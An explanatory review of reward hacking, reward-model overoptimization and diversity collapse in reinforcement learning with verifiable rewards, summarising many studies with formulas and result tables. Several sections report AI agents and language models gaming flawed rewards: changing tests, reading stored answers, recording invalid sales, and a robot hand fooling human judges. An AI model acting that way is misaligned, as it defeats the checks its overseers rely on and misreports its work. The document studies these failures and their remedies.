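The best-known early case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which OpenAI used in 2016 to test learning agents. The agent was rewarded with the game's own score, which counts targets hit along the course. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Dharna and colleagues point out that the placement of the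 targets also contributed, since the same score might have produced a boat that raced if the targets had been elsewhere.

In 2022, Pan and colleagues measured this problem using nine flawed proxies across four simulations (road traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game). They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on both the proxy and the true reward. They then gave the agents larger networks, longer training, finer control or better sensors. The more capable agents often scored higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, suddenly for four of those five.

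In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted a short average commute but rewarded the agent for a high average speed. An agent with a small neural network let its cars merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The designers could not have predicted this from the results for smaller networks.

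True reward fell in one of four cases when the proxy measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and in three of four when it replaced one quantity with another, as speed replaced commuting time. The sample is small, but the difference fits the mathematics, because a wrong weight distorts a trade-off, while a wrong quantity may leave out what people care about altogether. Most of the proxies correlated strongly with the true reward, so a high correlation did not prevent these failures.

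Designers of language models usually can't write down a reward for a good answer, so they train one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. To measure how far this training can go, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the gold model could easily score any answer, they could see the true score as well as the proxy's.

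They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far a policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of log[π(answer) / π₀(answer)]

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the new one, and the average is over the new policy's answers. A policy that always gives an answer which the starting policy gave 1% of the time has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true score followed two formulas:

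best of n samples: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the early gains and β the strength of the later decline. For example, if α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more would make the result worse. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

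Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but did not reach its peak any sooner. The mild version of Goodhart's law cannot fully explain the decline, because independent normal noise would let the true score keep rising. The gold model was a network of the same family as its proxies, so people's judgments could differ from the proxies in ways the experiment could not reproduce.

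Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. If the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no method can gain more than

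σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Past the point where K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation has no information left to use. The logarithm also makes feedback a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 24%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

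### What a policy looks like past the peak

Dharna and colleagues describe an example in *AI Finds A Way*, their August 2026 collection of 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. A team at OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. Every story the model began ended up at a wedding party. Usually the plot led there sensibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that the reward model measured sentiment poorly and was more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

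The story dates from 2022 or earlier. Sixteen of the 26 accounts had not been published before. A collection like this shows how varied reward hacking is, but not how often it happens, because researchers remember mainly the surprising runs.

### Rates in tests of language models

Two studies from May 2026 measured how often models exploit flawed rewards. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step jobs such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, but also shortcuts like those that real test systems often leave open, such as reading an answer stored nearby, skipping a required step or changing the test. A program checked the results on hidden data and searched the models' command logs for shortcuts, so a run could count as both correct and dishonest. Each job also had a harder version with the same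 shortcuts, but which took more work to complete honestly.

| Model | Runs with an exploit, standard version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The exploit rate rose on the harder version for all 13 models, although the rises for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own. In multi-step tasks, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the model could not check itself. Where their reasoning was visible, the models explicitly justified 72% of the exploits, typically on the grounds that the shortcut was more efficient. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest models.

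In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested models in eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, a model has to complete a list of tasks, but one task's description is missing, and the model can either report this or invent an answer. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model they tested gamed its instructions in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the Claude models least often. Models set to reason for longer gamed their instructions slightly more often, though the effect differed between settings.

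Both studies suggest that reinforcement learning is a cause. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the rate was 32% to 170% higher afterwards, in relative terms. The increase was much larger in the coding settings, which resemble the training tasks. Thaman found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero had 23 times the rate of DeepSeek-V3. Both models were built from the same base model, but R1-Zero was trained directly from it by reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples.

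The direction is consistent, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared DeepSeek-V3 with the related model R1 and found an increase of only 56%. In both studies, the models being compared differed in more than their reinforcement learning. Some models also lacked the skill to finish the more complicated tasks before this training, so they could not have gamed them. Part of the increase may therefore reflect greater ability.

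### Training can only reinforce an exploit the agent tries

Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that has already earned reward, so it cannot reinforce an exploit that never occurs during training. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the exploit, there is about a 10% chance that it will occur at least once in 10,000 attempts, and it will almost certainly occur in a million.

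Exploits also make up a much larger share of rewarded attempts early in training when a task is hard to solve honestly. Suppose a model solves 1% of its problems honestly and finds an equally rewarded exploit in 0.1% of attempts. One in eleven rewarded attempts is then an exploit, and training strengthens it along with the honest solutions. If the model solved half the problems honestly, the share would be about one in 500.

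*Investigating reward hacking* describes an attempt by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, to produce reward hacking. The group built about 750 coding problems with flawed verifiers, covering 26 types of exploit, and trained models from the Qwen 3 family on them. The models learned to exploit the flaws very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Some of the apparent hacks were real attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the verifier had missed.

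EleutherAI fine-tuned four models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on another 13. When asked to look for exploits, two of the four, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, each succeeded in about 35% of cases. When not asked, GPT-OSS still did so in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A model may therefore be able to find exploits but rarely try to, so seeing no exploits during training is weak evidence that the reward is sound.

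Better exploration can lead an agent to exploit flaws in how its success is measured. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the dungeon game NetHack whose task was to reach a character several levels down. With an exploration reward based on a language model's estimates of progress, the agent recorded an unprecedented 40% success rate without leaving the first level, where a rare event in the game could trigger the success check. Earlier agents had explored too little to find this flaw.

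More skill at the intended task can instead make an agent less likely to exploit a flawed reward, as Çağatan and Zhao's explanation of their grid puzzles would predict. Another agent in the collection learned Minecraft from videos of human players and then trained on rewards for making items. It found a glitch that earned the reward without producing a usable item, and it never got as far as making a simple tool. A version with extra training on the opening minutes of human games did not get stuck this way, because it already knew how to make the early items, and real items led to larger rewards later.

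### Better measures and explicit constraints

The most direct remedy is to repair the measure. In Thaman's benchmark, stricter checks, protected files and less access to information near the task cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate hardly changed, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Designers have to keep spending time on repairs, because each one addresses shortcuts that someone has already noticed. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler shortcuts.

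Replacing an automatic measure with a human judge introduces a different weakness, because the system can learn to fool the judge. Dharna and colleagues recall a robot hand that people rewarded when it appeared on camera to be holding an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object. The researchers training it fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

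A designer can also leave the proxy alone and forbid the exploits. Osei's cleaning gridworld from October 2026 is a rare case in which this comes with an exact guarantee. Delivering a patch of dirt, covering it, and picking it up without delivering it all raise the proxy by one point. If the designer charges a cost of one for each covered or undelivered patch, then in every episode

proxy gain = true reward + cost

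The original agent gained 2 on the proxy, from a true reward of 0 and a cost of 2. The agent with the penalty gained 3, from a true reward of 2 and a cost of 1. If the designer could cap the cost at K, the true reward would be at least the proxy gain minus K.

This guarantee depends on a complete list of ways to cheat, which is easy to make for 25 cells and six actions but very hard for a real house. A cap also doesn't make the agent useful, since an agent that does nothing stays within the cap. Osei's experiment used a penalty rather than a cap. It doesn't show how much the penalty achieved by itself, because the second agent also had honest demonstrations and 800 training episodes instead of 500. Where designers know which option is dangerous, they can remove it, as engineers did when they stopped a fusion reactor's controller from using certain magnetic coils.

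For language models, a constraint can be a sentence in the prompt. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the particular exploit in each setting. This lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It nearly eliminated gaming in the sales setting but helped much less in coding. They expect such instructions to work less well in real use, where nobody knows in advance which exploit to name.

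### Staying close to the starting policy

A remedy that needs no list of exploits is to penalise the agent for changing too much. In RLHF, designers commonly train the model to maximise

reward − β × KL

where the KL divergence is again the distance from the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting policy, so its scores should be most reliable near that policy.

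The KL penalty doesn't distinguish good discoveries from bad ones. If the starting policy gives a certain answer once in a million times, giving it every time produces a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, whether the answer is a brilliant proof or an exploit. A strong penalty therefore also suppresses some of the surprising solutions that are a reason to use reinforcement learning.

A KL penalty may protect less than it seems to. When Gao and colleagues added one, the true score at any given distance from the starting policy was no better than without it. The penalty made the model stop sooner and widened the gap between proxy and true score. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

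Heavy-tailed errors are a more basic problem. Suppose one answer in a million receives a proxy score above 1,000 by mistake. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.08, because the other 99% of its answers are unchanged. If scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most 0.4 standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed error, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value.

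They then tested two open reward models, whose scores looked light-tailed. Using the highest-scoring text from a deliberate search in 1% of answers would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. So this failure was not a danger for those models. It could still affect other rewards, such as a program's measured speed or a trading profit, if a single error can produce an enormous number.

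### Stopping early

If true reward rises before it falls, the designer can stop training near the peak. Karwowski and colleagues (2024) explain the turning point geometrically. In Aouad and colleagues' summary, optimisation reaches a boundary of the possible behaviours, where the proxy and the true reward point in different directions.

For example, suppose a robot has eight hours to clean floors and cupboards, and before training it does neither. An hour on floors is worth 1 and an hour on cupboards is worth 2, but the proxy swaps these values. Training that follows the steepest rise in the proxy adds two hours of floors for each hour of cupboards. When all eight hours are in use, the proxy reward is 13.3 and the true reward is 10.7. After that, the robot can raise the proxy reward only by moving time from cupboards to floors. It ends up spending all eight hours on floors, which raises the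 proxy reward to 16 but lowers the true reward to 8.

Stopping when the day is full saves 2.7 points but leaves the robot well short of the 16 it could have earned by cleaning only cupboards. Early stopping limits the damage from a bad proxy but does not make up for what the proxy fails to measure. Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for when to stop, which requires a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward can differ. Without such a limit, the designer has to check the true reward from time to time. These checks may be expensive, and because the true reward can fall suddenly, as Pan and colleagues found, the last check before a collapse can look good.

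In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) extend the argument from training time to ability. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour in the same environment is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. This supports stopping early on purpose, although the right limit is as hard to find as the peak.

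### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how strongly an agent optimises. The agent ranks the options that a trusted starting policy would produce, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, without favouring the very top. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* lists it as a possible alternative to maximising a reward.

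With normal noise, as in the example of the 100 candidates, picking at random from the top tenth gives an answer worth about 1.2 on average, compared with 1.8 for the top scorer. But it also limits how often rare disasters can happen. If q is the fraction the agent picks from, each option becomes at most 1/q times as likely as under the starting policy. With q at 0.1, an exploit that the starting policy would produce once in 10,000 answers appears at most once in 1,000. If the designer always took the best of 100 and the exploit always scored highest, it would appear about once in 100.

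The guarantee is only as good as the starting policy. If that policy shows a harmful habit 5% of the time, a tenfold increase could put the habit in half of all answers. The guarantee also weakens if the agent makes a separate random choice at every step, because a factor of 10 at each of five steps multiplies to 100,000. Making q smaller brings back the original problem. Kwa and colleagues' result about thresholds applies to an agent that picks at random above a proxy score, so with heavy-tailed errors a stricter cut-off eventually selects only for error. A solution that the starting policy would almost never produce also remains almost as rare, however good it is.

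## How training on checkable answers narrows what a language model tries

A program that checks answers is usually a better source of reward than a network that predicts what people will like. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, checking for that answer leaves much less room for reward hacking. But as training on this reward makes a language model better at answering correctly on its first attempt, the model tries fewer approaches and may drop the only ones that solved the hardest problems.

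### One step of RLVR

Most of the studies below use an RLVR algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. Mark each answer with the verifier, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. Calculate each answer's advantage, which is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the group's standard deviation.
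4. Adjust the model's weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

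Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage because the verifier scores only the result. Training therefore also makes pointless steps in a correct solution more likely.

### Why the model's choices become less varied

Researchers measure the spread of a model's choices by their entropy:

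H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17.

RLVR can lower entropy even when several approaches are correct. Suppose a model uses a common approach 60% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, and both always work. The other 30% of the time, it uses an approach that always fails. The average mark is 0.7, so the two good approaches are each 0.3 above average and the bad one is 0.7 below. This difference from the average is called the advantage. In a simplified setup where each approach has its own adjustable score, one training step changes that score in proportion to probability × advantage, because the model samples common approaches more often. The products are 0.18 for the common approach, 0.03 for the rare one and −0.21 for the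 bad one, so the common approach's score rises six times as much as the rare one's.

With a step size of 1, the three probabilities become 67.5%, 9.7% and 22.8%. The model now succeeds 77% of the time instead of 70%, but the rare approach has become less likely even though it never fails. At the next step the model samples the common approach even more often, so the gap between the two keeps growing.

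Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived a general rule for this effect. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give it as

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. Entropy falls when the model's likeliest choices are also the ones that earn more than average. If only the rare approach in the example worked, the covariance would be negative and entropy would rise. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stays mostly positive during training, presumably because a fairly good model is usually right when it is confident.

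They trained eleven open models with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relationship between performance R and entropy fitted the curve

R = −a × eᴴ + b

where a and b are constants for each setting. Performance therefore has a predictable ceiling of b − a, which the model reaches when its entropy is zero. Xu and colleagues saw an even quicker collapse with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose entropy dropped from about 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly in the first 50 steps.

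The algorithm's safety limits add to the problem. GRPO commonly stops reinforcing a token once its probability reaches 1.2 times what it was when the model produced the answers. A token at 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before the limit applies, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that adjusting these limits can prevent the collapse. But the limits can't be its main cause, because Xu and colleagues found almost the same fall in a version that updates the model only once per batch, where the limits have no effect.

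Low entropy can be harmless, since a model that always gives the right answer has zero entropy. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence matches its accuracy less closely. Researchers have to let the model try each problem many times to find out whether it has lost useful approaches.

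### What repeated attempts measure

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems.

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before RLVR, solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 is now 45%, but its pass@100 is only 50%. The base model scores higher than the trained model when each gets 14 or more attempts per problem.

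Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR, using tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

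A mathematics verifier checks only the final answer, so the base models could have passed by guessing. To test this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model gave sound solutions to 23 of its 25. The same reversal also appeared in the programming results, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

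Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more likely to find solutions the base model can already produce, but does not add new ways of reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions from a stronger one, did extend the range of problems it could solve. Here, "can already produce" has to mean within a realistic number of attempts, because even random typing would eventually produce a proof. Yue and colleagues accept this and point out that 128 or 1,024 attempts are well within practical limits.

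### Losses that can hide gains

A model's pass@k can fall even as it learns to solve new problems, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 20 epochs, or passes, through about 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight answers to each problem in each epoch. From epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

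In their example, one of the model's eight answers to a problem is correct. If the model's true success rate is 1/8, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Pass@256 is then practically 100%, and further training on this problem can't raise it. Standard RLVR still trains on such problems, which narrows the model's choices. Problems with at least seven of eight answers correct received 16% of the training weight at the start and 64% by the end.

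But one success in eight attempts is only weak evidence that the model's success rate is 1/8. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time still has about an 8% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is about 92%, which leaves some room for improvement. Chen and colleagues also allowed for this uncertainty by treating all success rates as equally likely beforehand. Under that assumption, a small increase in the success rate raises pass@256 about 32 times as much when none of the eight answers was correct as when one was. Their argument therefore still holds, although "practically 100%" is too strong for some problems.

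They tested it by training only on problems where all eight sampled answers were wrong. GRPO gives no training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, so they used rewards of +1 and −1 without comparing answers within the group. Training then made the sampled wrong answers less likely, which left more probability for other answers, including any rare correct one. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

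The researchers also tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems. This evidence is less direct, because a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The base model might have solved some of the newly solvable problems in another 256 attempts.

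### Which problems the model loses

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, looked for the losses among problems that the base model solves rarely but not never. These are problems with a success rate below 10% and a pass@256 above 40%. GRPO often gets no information about them:

| Base model's success rate | Chance that all eight answers are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
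| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

When a model trains with GRPO, updates from other problems change the same weights, so a rare correct solution can disappear before the model has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. This can happen even though GRPO does not directly reward wrong answers when every answer in a group is wrong. If each problem had its own policy and training used exact averages instead of samples, the chance of solving each problem would never fall.

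Zhou trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model three times on competition mathematics. Average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%. Pass@256 slipped only from 69.1% to 68.3% overall, but it fell by 39 points on the rarely solved problems. The paper lists 654 lost problems in this group but only 201 among all problems. These counts are hard to reconcile, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, pass@256 rose slightly, from 96.2% to 97.2%.

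Zhou's remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, first samples eight answers to each problem from the base model. If at least one is correct, the model trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, a KL penalty keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. This raised pass@1 to 29.0% and pass@256 to 73.0%.

Chen and colleagues improved pass@256 by training on the same kind of problem that Zhou protects from training. The two results are compatible if the damage comes mainly from training on other problems. In that case, making wrong answers less likely and keeping the model near its starting point would both counteract the damage, but these papers don't compare the two methods directly.

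### Is narrowing unavoidable?

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of training, every gain in pass@1 makes at least one problem harder. The language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies with the same probabilities for every problem, and each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. Raising the probability of one strategy lowers the probability of another, so the model becomes less likely to solve the problems that need the other strategy.

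For example, suppose strategy A solves two of three problems and strategy B solves only the other one. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises the share of A to 90%, pass@1 rises to 63%, but pass@10 drops to 88% because the success rate per attempt on the third problem falls from 50% to 10%.

The result does not apply when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, because using it more often does no harm. The base model can overtake the trained one only if the loss also affects the hardest problems, which requires the further assumption that only below-average strategies solve them.

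The main difference between this model and a real language model is that the language model reads the problem before choosing a strategy. It could learn to use A on the first two problems and B on the third, and lose nothing. It could also learn a strategy that was not in the original set. Liu concludes in the abstract that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier", but the theorem supports this only when neither kind of learning occurs. Zhou's results, which show gains at both pass@1 and pass@256, do not fit those conditions.

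### Ways to keep more approaches

The most direct remedy is to control entropy during training. Xu and colleagues calculate how much each token's update would raise or lower entropy, then rescale the two kinds of update until they balance. If the lowering updates add up to 3 units and the raising updates to 1, multiplying the first by 0.5 and the second by 1.5 gives 1.5 units each. Cui and colleagues limit updates from the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. One version of their method averaged 52.2% on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 45.8% for GRPO, according to *Recipe*, a documentation page for the verl training library.

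Stopping training early also helps, as it does when the reward is a bad proxy. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4%, still below the base model's 80.9%. It also lowered pass@1 from 38.9% to 36.0%. Their own method instead weights each problem by how much it could still raise pass@k, and skips problems that could add little.

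Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined RLVR with solutions written by a teacher. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to see which problems the model could solve. They then took ten problems that it barely solved and ten that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to those 20, and continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

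The base models had left 538 problems unsolved, counting each model separately. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed 38 that they had solved before. Because the teacher supplied solutions, these results do not show the effect of reward alone. The ordinary RLVR runs are better evidence of that effect, and their results were mixed. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7% for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 20% to 10% for Llama. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a few solutions make a large difference.

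Ba and colleagues replaced GRPO with an evolution strategy, which searches by altering the model's weights instead of reinforcing particular answers. At each step it makes 32 copies of the model with random changes to all the weights and tests them. It then moves the original in the direction of the changes that scored well:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (standardised score × random change)

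where α sets the step size. Varied copies are useful because their failures differ. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time and another 90%, one attempt from each succeeds 91% of the time, while two attempts from a model with a 50% success rate succeed 75% of the time. The final result is a single model, however, so it keeps this advantage only under further conditions.

Ba and colleagues compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, using the same amount of computation for each. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on six benchmarks. In 15 of the 18 comparisons, GRPO scored below the base model on both pass@16 and pass@32. The evolution strategy raised average pass@32 for all three models, but by only 0.1 to 1.8 points, and it slightly lowered average pass@1 for the largest model, which has 7 billion parameters. When they trained another model on harder mathematics, GRPO raised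 average pass@32 from 77.4% to 78.0%, and the evolution strategy raised it to 78.9%.

A novelty reward is another option, but rewarding every unusual answer would also reward unusual mistakes. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, give the bonus only to correct answers. A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the bonus is

novelty = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier answer

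for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. If the closest earlier answer has a similarity of 0.7, the bonus is 0.3. The program adds this after GRPO has calculated the advantages, so the model can still learn from a group in which every answer is correct.

ExTra also reuses failed attempts. It picks a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the model continue from there, much as Go-Explore returns to a saved state before exploring. Reusing attempts this way lowered pass@16 by 1.2 points compared with GRPO when used alone, while the novelty bonus alone raised it by 4.2. Together they raised it by 6.8, probably because the bonus meant there was a wider choice of partial solutions to continue. Making the bonus five times larger cut pass@16 from 73.2% to 60.9%, below GRPO's 66.4%.

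Each row below shows pass@1 followed by pass@k. The rows use different models and tests, so only the figures within a row are comparable.

| Study and test | Base model | GRPO or ordinary RLVR | Modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500, k = 256 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 77.5 / 93.0 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| Zhou, Omni-MATH, k = 256 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 29.0 / 73.0 |
| Cai and colleagues, five models, three benchmarks, k = 256 | 8.0 / 49.0 | 12.8 / 48.5 | 17.5 / 58.8 |
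| Ba and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, six benchmarks, k = 32 | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B, six benchmarks, k = 16 | – | 47.1 / 66.4 | 52.0 / 73.2 |

ExTra's comparison shows that the method preserves more variety than GRPO. It doesn't show that the method solves problems the base model can't, because it leaves out the base model and stops at 16 attempts.

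### How far the findings extend

Ordinary RLVR can raise pass@1 while lowering both entropy and pass@k at large k. Several groups have found this with different models and algorithms, though the drop in pass@k is weak or absent on some benchmarks and for some models.

The effect may be larger or smaller in the largest systems. These studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had 8 billion or fewer. The training used mainly mathematics problems with short answers. A larger model might start with more ways to solve each problem, and training on more varied tasks might preserve more of them. Yue and colleagues suggest longer training and tasks with many rounds of interaction as possible ways to get new abilities from reinforcement learning.

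Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. If a model goes from solving a problem once in 100,000 attempts to solving it once in three, the user can do something that was impractical before. A researcher who counts only solutions that the base model could never produce would call this a change in probability rather than a new ability. Sampling can't prove that the base model could never solve a problem, because the next attempt might succeed no matter how many have failed.

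### When one reliable answer is enough

Pass@k counts a success if any of the k answers is correct, so it is useful only to someone who can tell which answer is correct. In the earlier example, a user who asks the base model about one problem 100 times gets about five correct answers and 95 wrong ones. A user who can't check them gets little help from a pass@100 of 99%. The trained model's 45% on the first attempt is far more useful to someone who wants one answer.

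Narrowing also does little harm if the lost approaches were only different ways to reach the same answers. On MATH500, Zhou's base model could already solve nearly every problem within 256 attempts. GRPO raised its pass@1 from 34.5% to 74.1% without reducing the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts.

This narrowing matters more when a verifier can check many attempts and one success is enough, as in a search for a proof of an open problem. It also matters if developers plan to continue training, because GRPO can rarely reinforce a correct approach that hardly ever appears among the sampled answers.

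## What a fixed reward teaches an agent to pursue

Training strengthens the behaviour that earned reward, and several different goals can produce the same behaviour. A verifier, for example, gives a correct answer the same score whatever process produced it. So a designer who knows the reward still doesn't know which goal the trained agent will pursue when those goals call for different actions.

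An agent's "goal" here is a summary of what it does across many situations. If an agent goes to the coin wherever the coin is, then the coin is its goal, whatever is happening inside its network.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they later put the coin elsewhere, the agents often ignored it and ran to the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a case of the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Its other example is a pneumonia-detection program that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

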